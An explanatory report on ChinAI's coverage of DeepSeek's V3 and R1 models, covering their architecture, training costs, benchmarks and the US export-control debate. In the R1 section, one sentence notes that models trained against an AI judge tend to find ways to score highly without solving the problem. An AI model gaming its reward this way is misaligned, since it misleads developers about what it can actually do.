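# ChinAI's coverage of DeepSeek, December 2024 to March 2025

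## The newsletter, the company and the two models

ChinAI is a newsletter, published most weeks, in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence into English. DeepSeek is an AI company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. It released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and another called R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. It matched the leading American reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. Attention then surged and technology shares fell, in an episode now known as the DeepSeek moment. The episode reopened the argument over how far China trails the United States in AI, on which Ding had held a definite view for years.

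### How ChinAI works

Ding started the newsletter in 2018. When he published its fourteenth issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, he was a graduate student at the University of Oxford and the China lead of the AI governance programme at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He now teaches at George Washington University.

A typical issue covers one Chinese text that Ding enjoyed reading that week, such as an article, a government white paper or a blog post. About three years into the project, he said on a McKinsey podcast that he translates the whole text, digests it for English speakers and adds some reading recommendations. The digest gives the context and his main takeaways, and links to the full translation in a shared document. Every couple of months, an "Around the Horn" issue, named after an American sports talk show, lists links to recent Chinese articles. All readers get the same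 content, and some pay as a kind of tip.

The project is based on the premise that, on many questions about AI in China, "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves", as Ding puts it in *ChinAI Newsletter*. They publish what they know in Chinese, and few outsiders read it. Most Chinese researchers can read English, and nearly all major Western research is immediately translated into Chinese, but little is translated the other way, as Ding observed in remarks reproduced in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019). A ChinAI translation is good evidence of what an informed Chinese writer thought, but weaker evidence of what Chinese writers thought in general, because one person chooses the texts.

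### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding's academic work is about how new technologies change the balance between great powers. He looks at how well states adapt a technology and spread it through their economies, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Technology and the rise of great powers*, a summary of his book of that name. Many other scholars focus on which country made the breakthrough. Ding calls his argument GPT diffusion theory. GPT here stands for "general-purpose technology", one that finds uses in almost every industry, as electricity did. Institutions are a large part of the explanation because they determine how widely an economy can take up an advance, according to the University of Oxford's page on *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

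Ding set out the steps in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023. A country that spreads a new technology widely gets faster productivity growth, sustained growth makes it richer than its rivals, and it can then turn that wealth into military and political influence, as Britain did after the first industrial revolution. Ding also accepted the interviewer's example of the United States in the late nineteenth century, which produced few major inventions of its own but was very good at building European advances, such as chemical engineering, into its industry. Ranking countries by their discoveries would not have predicted America's rise.

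Ding thought American policymakers were making this mistake about China by counting research spending, patents and top scientists, measures on which China scored extremely well. But China looked like a middling power when he considered how many businesses had adopted information technologies or how closely universities worked with industry. To gauge the supply of ordinary AI engineers, he also used a low bar, counting the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference. About 400 American universities qualified, compared with about 100 Chinese ones.

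Mobile payments and high-speed rail are awkward cases for this view, because both spread through China very fast. Ding answered that China had no entrenched credit-card system to displace, and that consumers need few skills to pay by phone. Cloud computing and industrial robots need skilled staff in every firm that adopts them, and China had lagged in adopting both. He expected AI to behave like the second group. That forecast rested on analogy, and a model cheap and simple enough to use might have weakened it.

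On this theory, a strong Chinese model is not by itself much evidence of national power, because it adds to China's record in innovation, where the country already looked good. But DeepSeek's models also affect diffusion. Ding told *Asterisk* that open-source methods, which speed diffusion, were not then available to Chinese companies. By January 2025 any Chinese firm could download a model close to the American frontier. That removed one of the obstacles he had listed, but the shortage of engineers remained.

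Ding also had a view on the capability gap, or how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Chinese laboratories had taken about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thought commercial pressure explained part of the delay, since the best Chinese laboratories belonged to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and had to meet targets for making money, while OpenAI and DeepMind had more freedom to experiment.

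### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, born in 1985, studied at Zhejiang University and went into quantitative trading, which uses computer models to choose trades. He and two classmates founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which came to use AI for all its strategies and bought supercomputers to run them. The first, in 2020, cost about 200 million yuan. Its replacement a year later cost 1 billion yuan and held 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a new research body to work on artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek was founded that July, and High-Flyer owned and funded it.

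ChinaTalk, another newsletter on Chinese technology, translated a long interview that Liang gave in July 2024. His Chinese interviewer described DeepSeek as the only one of the country's seven large-model start-ups that focused on research and made no consumer products, and noted that it had raised no outside capital. DeepSeek was already well known in the industry for its prices. In May 2024 its V2 model had lowered the cost of inference (running a trained model to answer users) to 1 yuan per million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That was about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba and other large Chinese companies soon cut their own prices.

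### V3 and its cost

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any given token. It can do this because it is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same large blocks of calculation. DeepSeek's engineers divided most of these blocks into many smaller networks, called experts, and added a router to choose among them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the router scores how well the token matches each expert, selects the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores. One additional expert processes every token. The router selects 8 of 256 experts, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a later paper on merging DeepSeek's models.

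A router can send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves chips idle. The usual remedy is to penalise this imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave each expert an adjustable bias that affected only its chance of being chosen, not how much its output counted. After every training step, they lowered the bias for overloaded experts and raised it for underloaded ones.

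*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) likens the experts to small specialised models, "one for maths, one for coding". This oversimplifies, because nobody assigns subjects to the experts and the division of labour emerges in training. The paper is more useful on the history of the design. Google had used it for translation in 2020, the French company Mistral had used it in a language model, and DeepSeek had published its own variant in January 2024, so V3's architecture built on earlier work.

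The saving is in calculation, but a computer that runs V3 must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of them. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a model made for the Chinese market. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. The cost follows by multiplication:

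- Main training run: 14.8 × 180,000 = 2.664 million chip-hours
- Training the model to handle longer texts: 0.119 million
- Final tuning for use as an assistant: 0.005 million
- Total: 2.788 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* recalculates the first line of the sum and gets about $5.3 million for the main training run. The figures are therefore consistent with one another, but they all come from DeepSeek.

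The $5.576 million covers one successful training run. DeepSeek's researchers say it excludes their earlier research and their trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so it leaves out the cost of buying a cluster, and it also leaves out salaries. V3's final tuning used outputs from an early model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model. Outsiders can only guess how much all this adds. Their estimates for V3 run from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, whom ChinaTalk cites, guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, about 25 times the number used in the V3 run. The $5.576 million is a fair measure of how efficiently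 DeepSeek trains a model once it knows what to do, but it is far less than the cost of becoming a company that can do so.

### R1 and how it learned

R1 starts from the V3 base model, the version before final tuning. Developers usually teach a model to reason by showing it worked solutions written by people. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek first tried to do without them. They gave the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and did not prescribe how it should reason. A simple program then checked whether the final number matched the known answer or the code passed its tests. The model received a reward for a correct answer and for keeping to the required format. They left out mathematical proofs, which were too hard to check automatically. They also avoided using a second AI model to judge the reasoning problems,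 because in long training runs a model tends to find ways to get high scores from the judge without solving the problem.

In the learning step, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and get 1 point while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the problems have to be hard but solvable. DeepSeek's method doesn't need the second network, about as large as the model, that an older method uses to predict how well each answer will turn out.

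This first experiment produced R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and correct its own work. However, its output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. For R1, the researchers therefore began with a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. They then trained on about 800,000 selected samples, roughly a quarter of which covered tasks other than reasoning, such as writing and translation, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

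The training cost of R1 became public only on 17 September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Training took 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Adding the official cost of V3 brings the total to $5.87 million. During the DeepSeek moment, the only official figure available was the one for V3. Epoch AI complained at the time that public discussion of R1 often confused the two stages of training.

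The *Nature* referees also raised the suspicion, which press reports had attributed to OpenAI researchers, that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned from copied reasoning examples, but accepted that V3's web training data contained text generated by other AI models. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out the charge. He told Scientific American, for its article *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it was good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

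### Full-parameter and distilled versions

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six much smaller models made by distillation. The company took existing open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and trained them on the same 800,000 samples, most of which came from R1's own training. The full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the distilled versions have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion. The table compares the full version and two of the distilled ones with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model.

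| Test | o1 | R1, full-parameter | Distilled, 32 billion | Distilled, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % | 79.2 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 28.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics), % | 96.4 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 83.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 75.7 | 71.5 | 62.1 | 33.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), % | 63.4 | 65.9 | 57.2 | 16.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 2061 | 2029 | 1691 | 954 |

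R1 and o1 were about level in mathematics and contest programming. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release, R1 averaged 11.3 problems out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.0. Elsewhere o1 was clearly ahead. It scored 47% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, against 30.1% for R1, and led by eight points on Aider, a test of code editing. DeepSeek took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so test conditions may have differed. The o1 in the table is the version of 17 December 2024, about a month older than R1, but OpenAI had released a preview in September.

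The distilled versions come closest to R1 in mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter model keeps most of R1's AIME score with a twentieth of the parameters. It also does far better than the 47% reached by a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled versions fall further behind on science questions and programming, and the smallest is poor at both. Each carries DeepSeek's name but is a Qwen or Llama model without V3's mixture of experts. A good laptop can run the smallest ones, but the full-parameter version needs a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory on its AI chips.

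## December 2024 to 20 January 2025: Chinese open-weight models before R1

ChinAI's readers had seen evidence of strong Chinese open-weight models for months before R1. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data and code private. In October 2024, Ding titled one issue "Alibaba Qwen2.5, the world's No. 1 open source model?" and the next "Chinese LLMs go global". More detailed evidence followed on 9 December in issue #291, *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones*. "Open source" is a loose term here. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), by researchers for a US congressional commission, calls a model fully open-source only if its code and training data are public too.

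### SuperCLUE's ranking

Issue #291 translated the October 2024 report of SuperCLUE, a Chinese team that tests Chinese and foreign models on tasks in Chinese. An earlier issue, *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, reported that university researchers, many from Westlake University, had developed the test. Ding had followed the team since May 2023. An earlier SuperCLUE ranking put Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-72B third, behind OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post.

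In May 2023 the best foreign model led the best Chinese one by 30.12%. By August 2024 the lead had shrunk to 1.29%. After OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1, the lead grew to about 8%.

Chinese developers did better among open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek's V2.5, a predecessor of V3, beat Meta's best Llama model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 68.90 points, 2.34 below the average of the world's top five closed models. Among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Chinese GLM-4-9B-chat ranked above Google's Gemma-2-9b-it.

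These figures overstate how well the Chinese models compare. Ding pointed out that the overall gap was for tasks in Chinese, where developers who train on more Chinese text have an advantage. The average of five closed models also doesn't show how far ahead the best one is. On SuperCLUE's hard tasks, which test high-level reasoning and following instructions precisely, o1-preview scored 64.89 and the top Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus, scored 51.09, which is 21% lower. The overall gap at the time was about 8%.

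In one of the hard questions, a company wants as many people as possible at a conference and can spend 1,000,000 yuan. The venue has an area of *A* square metres and holds at most *P* people, and food and drink cost *c* per person. The rent per square metre is *k* times the number of people, *p*, so the total cost is *kpA* + *cp*. The budget therefore covers 1,000,000 / (*kA* + *c*) people, and the answer is that number or *P*, whichever is smaller. The question specifies a university method, Lagrange multipliers, but school algebra is enough. The hard part is turning the description into the right equation and keeping track of the limits. DeepSeek was about to train R1's reasoning on problems of this general kind, with answers that a program can check, so R1 went on to address the weakness that Ding's readers saw in December.

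Cheung (2024), in the Jamestown Foundation note *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*, drew a more sceptical lesson from the same report. Foreign models still led in reasoning, in tasks that combine text with images or sound, and in acting as agents. Cheung thought the claim that Chinese open models led the world showed the risk of measuring "leadership" at all, since Chinese and American models have different strengths and a skill may be worth more in one country than in the other. This is a fair criticism of the headline, but the comparison with Llama was between models that a Chinese firm could download, and a test in Chinese is the relevant one for a firm that works in Chinese. The SuperCLUE result was therefore better evidence about the spread of AI through China's economy, which Ding cares about most, than about the capability gap.

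DeepSeek was only one of several companies in this coverage. Ding wrote in #291 that it had "really impressed lately", but Alibaba's model had the headline score. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *DeepSeek*, writing that China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. This seems overstated, since DeepSeek had set off a price war in May 2024.

### ModelBest's small models

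DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December, during a break between issues of ChinAI. On 13 January, Ding linked to Zvi Mowshowitz's English-language analysis of the model, "DeepSeek v3: The Six Million Dollar Model". A week later, on the day R1 came out, he published issue #296, "DeepSeek goes left, ModelBest goes right". It included a translation of an article from the Chinese outlet AItechtalk and a link to a profile of the Beijing company ModelBest from issue #199.

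DeepSeek's V3 runs in data centres, while ModelBest makes its MiniCPM series, launched in February 2024, for phones, personal computers, cars, robots and wearable devices. Both companies pursue efficiency, but of different kinds. V3's design reduces computation but not memory use, since the machine must hold all 671 billion parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes at one byte each, roughly an eightieth as much, so it can run on a device people already own.

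A small model also works without an internet connection and keeps the user's data on the device. In 2026 ModelBest launched a car assistant, SuperMate, that runs entirely on the car's computer. According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, SuperMate could detect in a demonstration when the driver was tired or a child in the back seat was doing something dangerous. When a passenger complained of feeling carsick, it opened a window and softened the suspension.

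### The densing law

ModelBest is betting that small models will keep getting better quickly. The case for this bet rests on the densing law, which researchers at Tsinghua University proposed in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), a month before issue #296. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. A model with 7 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 14 billion therefore has a density of 2.

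The researchers estimated the density of 29 open-weight base models and fitted a curve to the best ones at each date. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, as *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts. A later estimate, for February 2023 to April 2025, was 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. If *N* is the number of parameters needed for some level of performance today, the number needed after *t* months is

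*N* × 2^(−*t*/3.5)

If density doubles every 3.5 months, the number of parameters needed for the same performance falls nearly eleven-fold in a year. A model with about 6.7 billion parameters, which could run on a good phone, would then match Qwen2.5-72B, the open-weight model that did so well on SuperCLUE's test. Li Dahai, ModelBest's chief executive, told Huanqiu that density improves five times as fast as chips do under Moore's law. That is about right if chip performance doubles every 18 months, since 18 divided by 3.5 is 5.1.

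The densing law describes how much more capable models with the same number of parameters become as developers improve their data, algorithms and architectures. The better-known scaling laws cover how a model's error falls as developers add parameters and data. The improvement described by the densing law may not continue, though the researchers expected it to last for "a considerable period". They also warned that models would soon do well on the existing tests, which evaluators would have to keep replacing.

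There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. First, the law's proposers have a stake in small models. They worked with OpenBMB, an open-source community that ModelBest and a Tsinghua laboratory set up together, according to ModelBest's slide deck on models for personal devices, *端侧通用人工智能大模型发展趋势及技术解析* (2024). Second, the 26 months of the later estimate contain more than seven doublings, or a gain of about 170-fold. It is hard to believe that a model with 400 million parameters could match one with 70 billion in everything a model does.

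*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that the law does not apply to factual knowledge. It tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Larger models scored higher, by about 4.5 percentage points for each doubling in size. If density doubled every 3.5 months, scores for models of a fixed size should have risen by 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or about 15 points a year. They rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

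Developers have evidently learned to get more reasoning into a small model, but not more facts. The 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, for example, lost less in mathematics than in science. A small model can still look up facts if it has access to a search tool or a company's documents. ModelBest's approach may therefore be good enough for a car assistant or a phone, and technologies spread widely through uses like these.

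### Liang's two interviews

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained his strategy in two interviews with Waves, part of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. They were the only media interviews he had given by the end of January 2025, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report republished by Fidelity. The journalist Yu Lili published the first in May 2023, just after Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced its AI laboratory, and the second in July 2024.

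In 2023, Liang was already planning to publish DeepSeek's training results. He told Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that DeepSeek could share most of them, so that even a small app could use large models cheaply and a few companies would not monopolise them. He expected the big companies to tie their models to their own platforms. When asked for a commercial reason to do basic research, he said there probably wasn't one. Venture capitalists had been wary for the same reason, as they wanted products quickly and a way to sell their stakes.

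By July 2024 Liang had a fuller argument for publishing, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* gives in English. The interviewer asked what would stop competitors from copying DeepSeek's new attention mechanism, which cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. Liang replied that secrecy gives only a temporary lead when a technology is changing so fast, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He saw a team that had learned how to innovate as the lasting advantage. In his view, publishing therefore gave away little, and it helped attract researchers, who like to see others build on their work. He also wanted other companies to make products on top of DeepSeek's models so that DeepSeek would not have to.

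R1 supports the claim about secrecy. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing its method, and DeepSeek matched the finished model on several mathematics tests within about four months. But the argument works best for a company like DeepSeek, which had High-Flyer's funding and didn't need to make money from its models. A start-up that depends on investors may need even a temporary lead.

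Liang thought some leads could last. He said that Nvidia's chips contain no secrets in principle, but that a rival would need time to build a team and catch up with the next generation, so Nvidia's position remained strong. This helps explain why he saw chips as the constraint, since DeepSeek could read about a better training method and try it the next week but could not make its own processors. He told Waves that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

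### A fourfold gap in efficiency

Liang also gave a rare estimate of how far China's best laboratories trailed in efficiency. He thought they might need twice the computing power for the same result because of a gap in model structure and training dynamics (how well a model learns during training). He thought they might also need twice the training data. A second, independent English translation of Yu's interview gives the same numbers.

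Suppose that the best foreign laboratory can train a certain model in 1 million chip-hours:

- With a twofold gap in structure and training dynamics, a Chinese laboratory needs 2 million
- It must also process twice as much data at that higher cost, which brings the total to 4 million

The gaps multiply because the extra data also has to pass through the less efficient process. Multiplying them is correct only if the two gaps are separate. If poor training dynamics are partly why a model needs more data, the calculation counts part of the loss twice, and the true figure is between two and four. Liang hedged both numbers, and outsiders could not check them because the leading American laboratories did not publish what their training runs had used.

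If the estimate was right, closing the fourfold efficiency gap would have helped a Chinese laboratory as much as having four times as many chips. A laboratory with that disadvantage and half as many chips as its American rival can do an eighth as much useful training. Export controls limited the number of chips, but DeepSeek could work on better methods itself, and Liang said the company was trying to close these gaps. V3, five months later, was at least a strong sign of progress, though measuring the gap would require an American cost as well as V3's published one.

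DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Waves in an interview translated by ChinaTalk that the real gap was between originality and imitation, though people often said that China was one or two years behind. Most Chinese companies had copied the architecture of Meta's Llama, which he considered two generations behind the best in training efficiency and inference cost. He blamed a lack of confidence and thirty years of Chinese companies putting profit first. DeepSeek-V2's developers had all trained in China, and many were recent graduates.

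Ding had given a similar explanation in 2023, when he attributed part of China's delay to commercial pressure on its laboratories. But Liang thinks China will remain a follower unless it invents things of its own, while Ding argues that a country can overtake others by making better use of their inventions, as the United States did in the nineteenth century.

### Who translated the interviews

Ding translated neither interview, but in issue #291 he included a "Long interview with DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng" among his recommended links for the week. He credited the English version to Zihan Wang, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, and acknowledged Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, where he had found it. ChinAI describes the text as a profile of DeepSeek. That description fits the July 2024 interview better than the 2023 one, which was mostly about High-Flyer.

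ChinaTalk had published its own translation in November 2024, according to its *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*. A third translator, Cosmia Nebula, translated both interviews into English. No issue from #291 to #306 is titled as a Liang interview, and the links Ding listed with issues #294 to #306 do not include one. His readers could thus have known Liang's views on openness and chips six weeks before R1, but only by following a link.

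### Chinese open-weight models after R1

Other Chinese laboratories soon followed DeepSeek in releasing open-weight models. Observers had doubted that start-ups without a hedge fund's backing could follow it, but Moonshot AI released its open-weight Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Z.ai, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax came next, according to ChinaTalk. Even the head of Baidu, who had argued for closed models, released the Ernie 4.5 models openly in June.

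Meinhardt and Nong (2025) wrote in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), that Chinese open-weight models had caught up with or overtaken their foreign rivals by December 2025. The Decoder, citing the brief, reported that 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best open American model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. The best closed models were still slightly ahead.

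R1 probably persuaded more Chinese companies to publish their models, but the technical advance in Chinese open-weight models began before its release. On a general capabilities index that The Decoder reproduces, these models were catching up from the middle of 2024, which agrees with SuperCLUE's findings that autumn. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) nevertheless traces much of this progress to R1.

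Meinhardt and Nong were less sure that the success would last. Chinese companies were trying various ways to earn money from models they gave away, and it was unclear which would work. Government support had contributed substantially to the success, along with other factors, and it might not continue.

Adoption abroad has kept growing. Fortune (2026) described start-ups, universities and medium-sized companies around the world adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to obtain, and called this a new form of soft power. Under Ding's theory, when a foreign company becomes more productive with a Chinese model, its own country's economy also gains.

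## 20 January to early February 2025: the R1 shock and the dispute over export controls

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. By 27 January its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That day the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Its shares fell about 17%, then rose about 9% the next day, leaving them roughly a tenth below their price before the fall. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Trump called it a wake-up call but also welcomed the prospect of the same results for less money.

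ChinAI's 27 January issue (#297) was a routine "Around the Horn", in which readers vote on which article Ding will translate next. The candidates included articles on data governance, AI-generated fake news in family chat groups and the scam industry on the Thai-Myanmar border. None of the titles mentions DeepSeek, but Ding discussed China's new chatbot on CNN that day and linked to the video in his next issue.

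In Washington, the argument was about export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022, tightened them a year later, and in its last week in office added a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) noted the irony that a Chinese company then made AI far easier to spread.

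### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more than ever. He thought V3 was the real innovation and that R1 mostly replicated OpenAI's o1. But he also thought V3 had cost about what one should expect:

- The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year
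- V3 came roughly a year after the American models it resembled, and was weaker by an amount worth another factor of two
- A cost eight times lower than theirs would therefore be normal

DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at $5.576 million. That fits this trend exactly if a comparable American model cost about $45 million, but Amodei said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

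The fourfold rate was his guess. In 2020 his team had estimated 1.68-fold a year, though that figure covered only better algorithms and he thought progress had sped up since. At the older rate, the normal saving would be about 3.4-fold and V3 would look well ahead of the trend. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, but two researchers outside the company, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, also found V3's reported cost unsurprising given how quickly algorithms had been improving.

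Amodei then argued that cheaper training doesn't make chips less important. If a new method halves the cost of a $10 million model, a company can save $5 million or spend the same $10 million on a better model. He expected companies to choose the better model, because better models are worth so much. He therefore found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling.

The rest of his case depended on his forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, he argued, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a while, and they might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI.

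Amodei valued DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips at around $1 billion. He argued that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that smuggling a million would be much harder. His argument is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek had proved the controls useless, but it is weaker support for his claim that they were working, because many of those chips were legal when DeepSeek bought them.

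### Too early to judge

Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, thought R1 could not settle the dispute over export controls because the controls had hardly begun to take effect. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get around the rules of October 2022 and which performed about as well for DeepSeek's purposes as the H100s sold in the United States. Washington did not ban sales of H800s to China until October 2023, and Chinese companies were still using data centres they had equipped before then. The controls would be tested when those companies needed to expand, while American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips.

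They also expected the controls to affect the use of AI more than any single training run. AI companies typically spent 60–80% of their computing power on running models for users and on related work. A chip shortage would therefore raise prices, limit the number of users and leave less capacity for generating new training data.

One piece of their evidence doesn't support the argument. They wrote that DeepSeek's leaders had acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in computing power despite the company's gains in efficiency. But Liang's fourfold figure, which dates from before V3, described a gap in efficiency, not a shortage of chips.

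Saying it is "too early" to judge the export controls can also become a permanent excuse. Heim and Huang partly avoided this by making a prediction that later readers could check: if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips to train, the controls would significantly hold China back.

### Whether scarcity helps

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued the opposite, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. American companies with plenty of chips had little reason to use them carefully, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find efficient methods. Once China could make leading chips of its own, it would have both the chips and the methods.

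A guest on ChinaTalk replied by asking why, if having fewer chips is better, the American companies' chips shouldn't be taken away too. This shows that a laboratory would rather have more chips, as Liang himself said, but it doesn't quite refute Brookings, whose argument was about what engineers learn under pressure. A shortage can hurt a company this year and still lead it to develop better methods within five years.

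One better objection is that DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could use them on far larger clusters. Another, which Heim and Huang suggested, is that discovering efficient methods takes chips, because engineers must run many experiments to learn what works. Chip scarcity probably influenced what DeepSeek worked on, but the company could do that work only because High-Flyer had bought so many chips early.

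### Ding's rejoinder

Ding answered Amodei on 3 February in issue #298, "A Rejoinder on DeepSeek and export controls". One assumption he disputed was the timeline for artificial general intelligence. He had been around the AI governance field since 2017 and had consistently heard that the technology was two years away. He called it the Bruno Caboclo of technologies, after a basketball player a commentator had described as "two years away from being two years away". Ding quoted the passage again in 2026, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

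The timeline matters because the benefits of the controls come before the drawbacks. In another critique, Ding warned that the controls could push China to develop its own advanced chips and suppliers to reorganise beyond the reach of future rules. Suppose the controls hold China back for five years, after which it can supply itself. If transformative AI arrives in two years, the United States gets the full benefit. If it arrives in fifteen, the benefit will be gone, and China will have a chip industry that it might otherwise have built more slowly.

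Amodei could reply that past false alarms are weak evidence about the next one, particularly as he had measured trends to cite and the forecasters of 2017 had much less. He could also defend the controls as insurance, worth having even if early arrival is only fairly likely. Ding's point still holds in a weaker form, because the controls have drawbacks that Amodei didn't account for in his essay.

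Heim and Huang's argument is harder for Ding to answer. His theory of diffusion ties national power to how widely a technology is used, and they expected the controls to do the most damage to wide use. Someone who accepts his theory might therefore want tighter controls than someone who cares only about the best model. Ding's best answer is again about time. If AI takes decades to spread, a shortage of chips in the first few years would do China little harm.

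Ding's doubts about the controls predated DeepSeek's success. Three months before V3, he called the American approach to the "chip war" unstrategic in the subtitle of issue #280, *Sour or Sweet Grapes* (2024), which is the first link in #298.

Issue #298 also carried a translation of "2025 Look-Ahead", a Chinese article on AI trends that asked what point in history AI development had reached. Its links also included a paper on MiniMax-01, a model that a Shanghai start-up competing with DeepSeek had described that January.

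### Two Chinese readings

On 26 January, the day before the crash, the investor Li Guangmi gathered dozens of Chinese AI researchers, investors and other practitioners for a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek. ChinaTalk translated a summary two days later. The participants were impressed, but they thought China was still replicating other people's solutions, because OpenAI had introduced reasoning models. They thought the next gap would depend on who came up with the next idea like that.

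They estimated that a follower needs about a tenth of the pioneer's computing power, because the pioneer also has to run all the attempts that fail. R1 therefore didn't mean that the next advance would take little computing power. They rejected the figure of 50,000 chips, and thought DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. If they were right, Amodei was wrong to say that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals.

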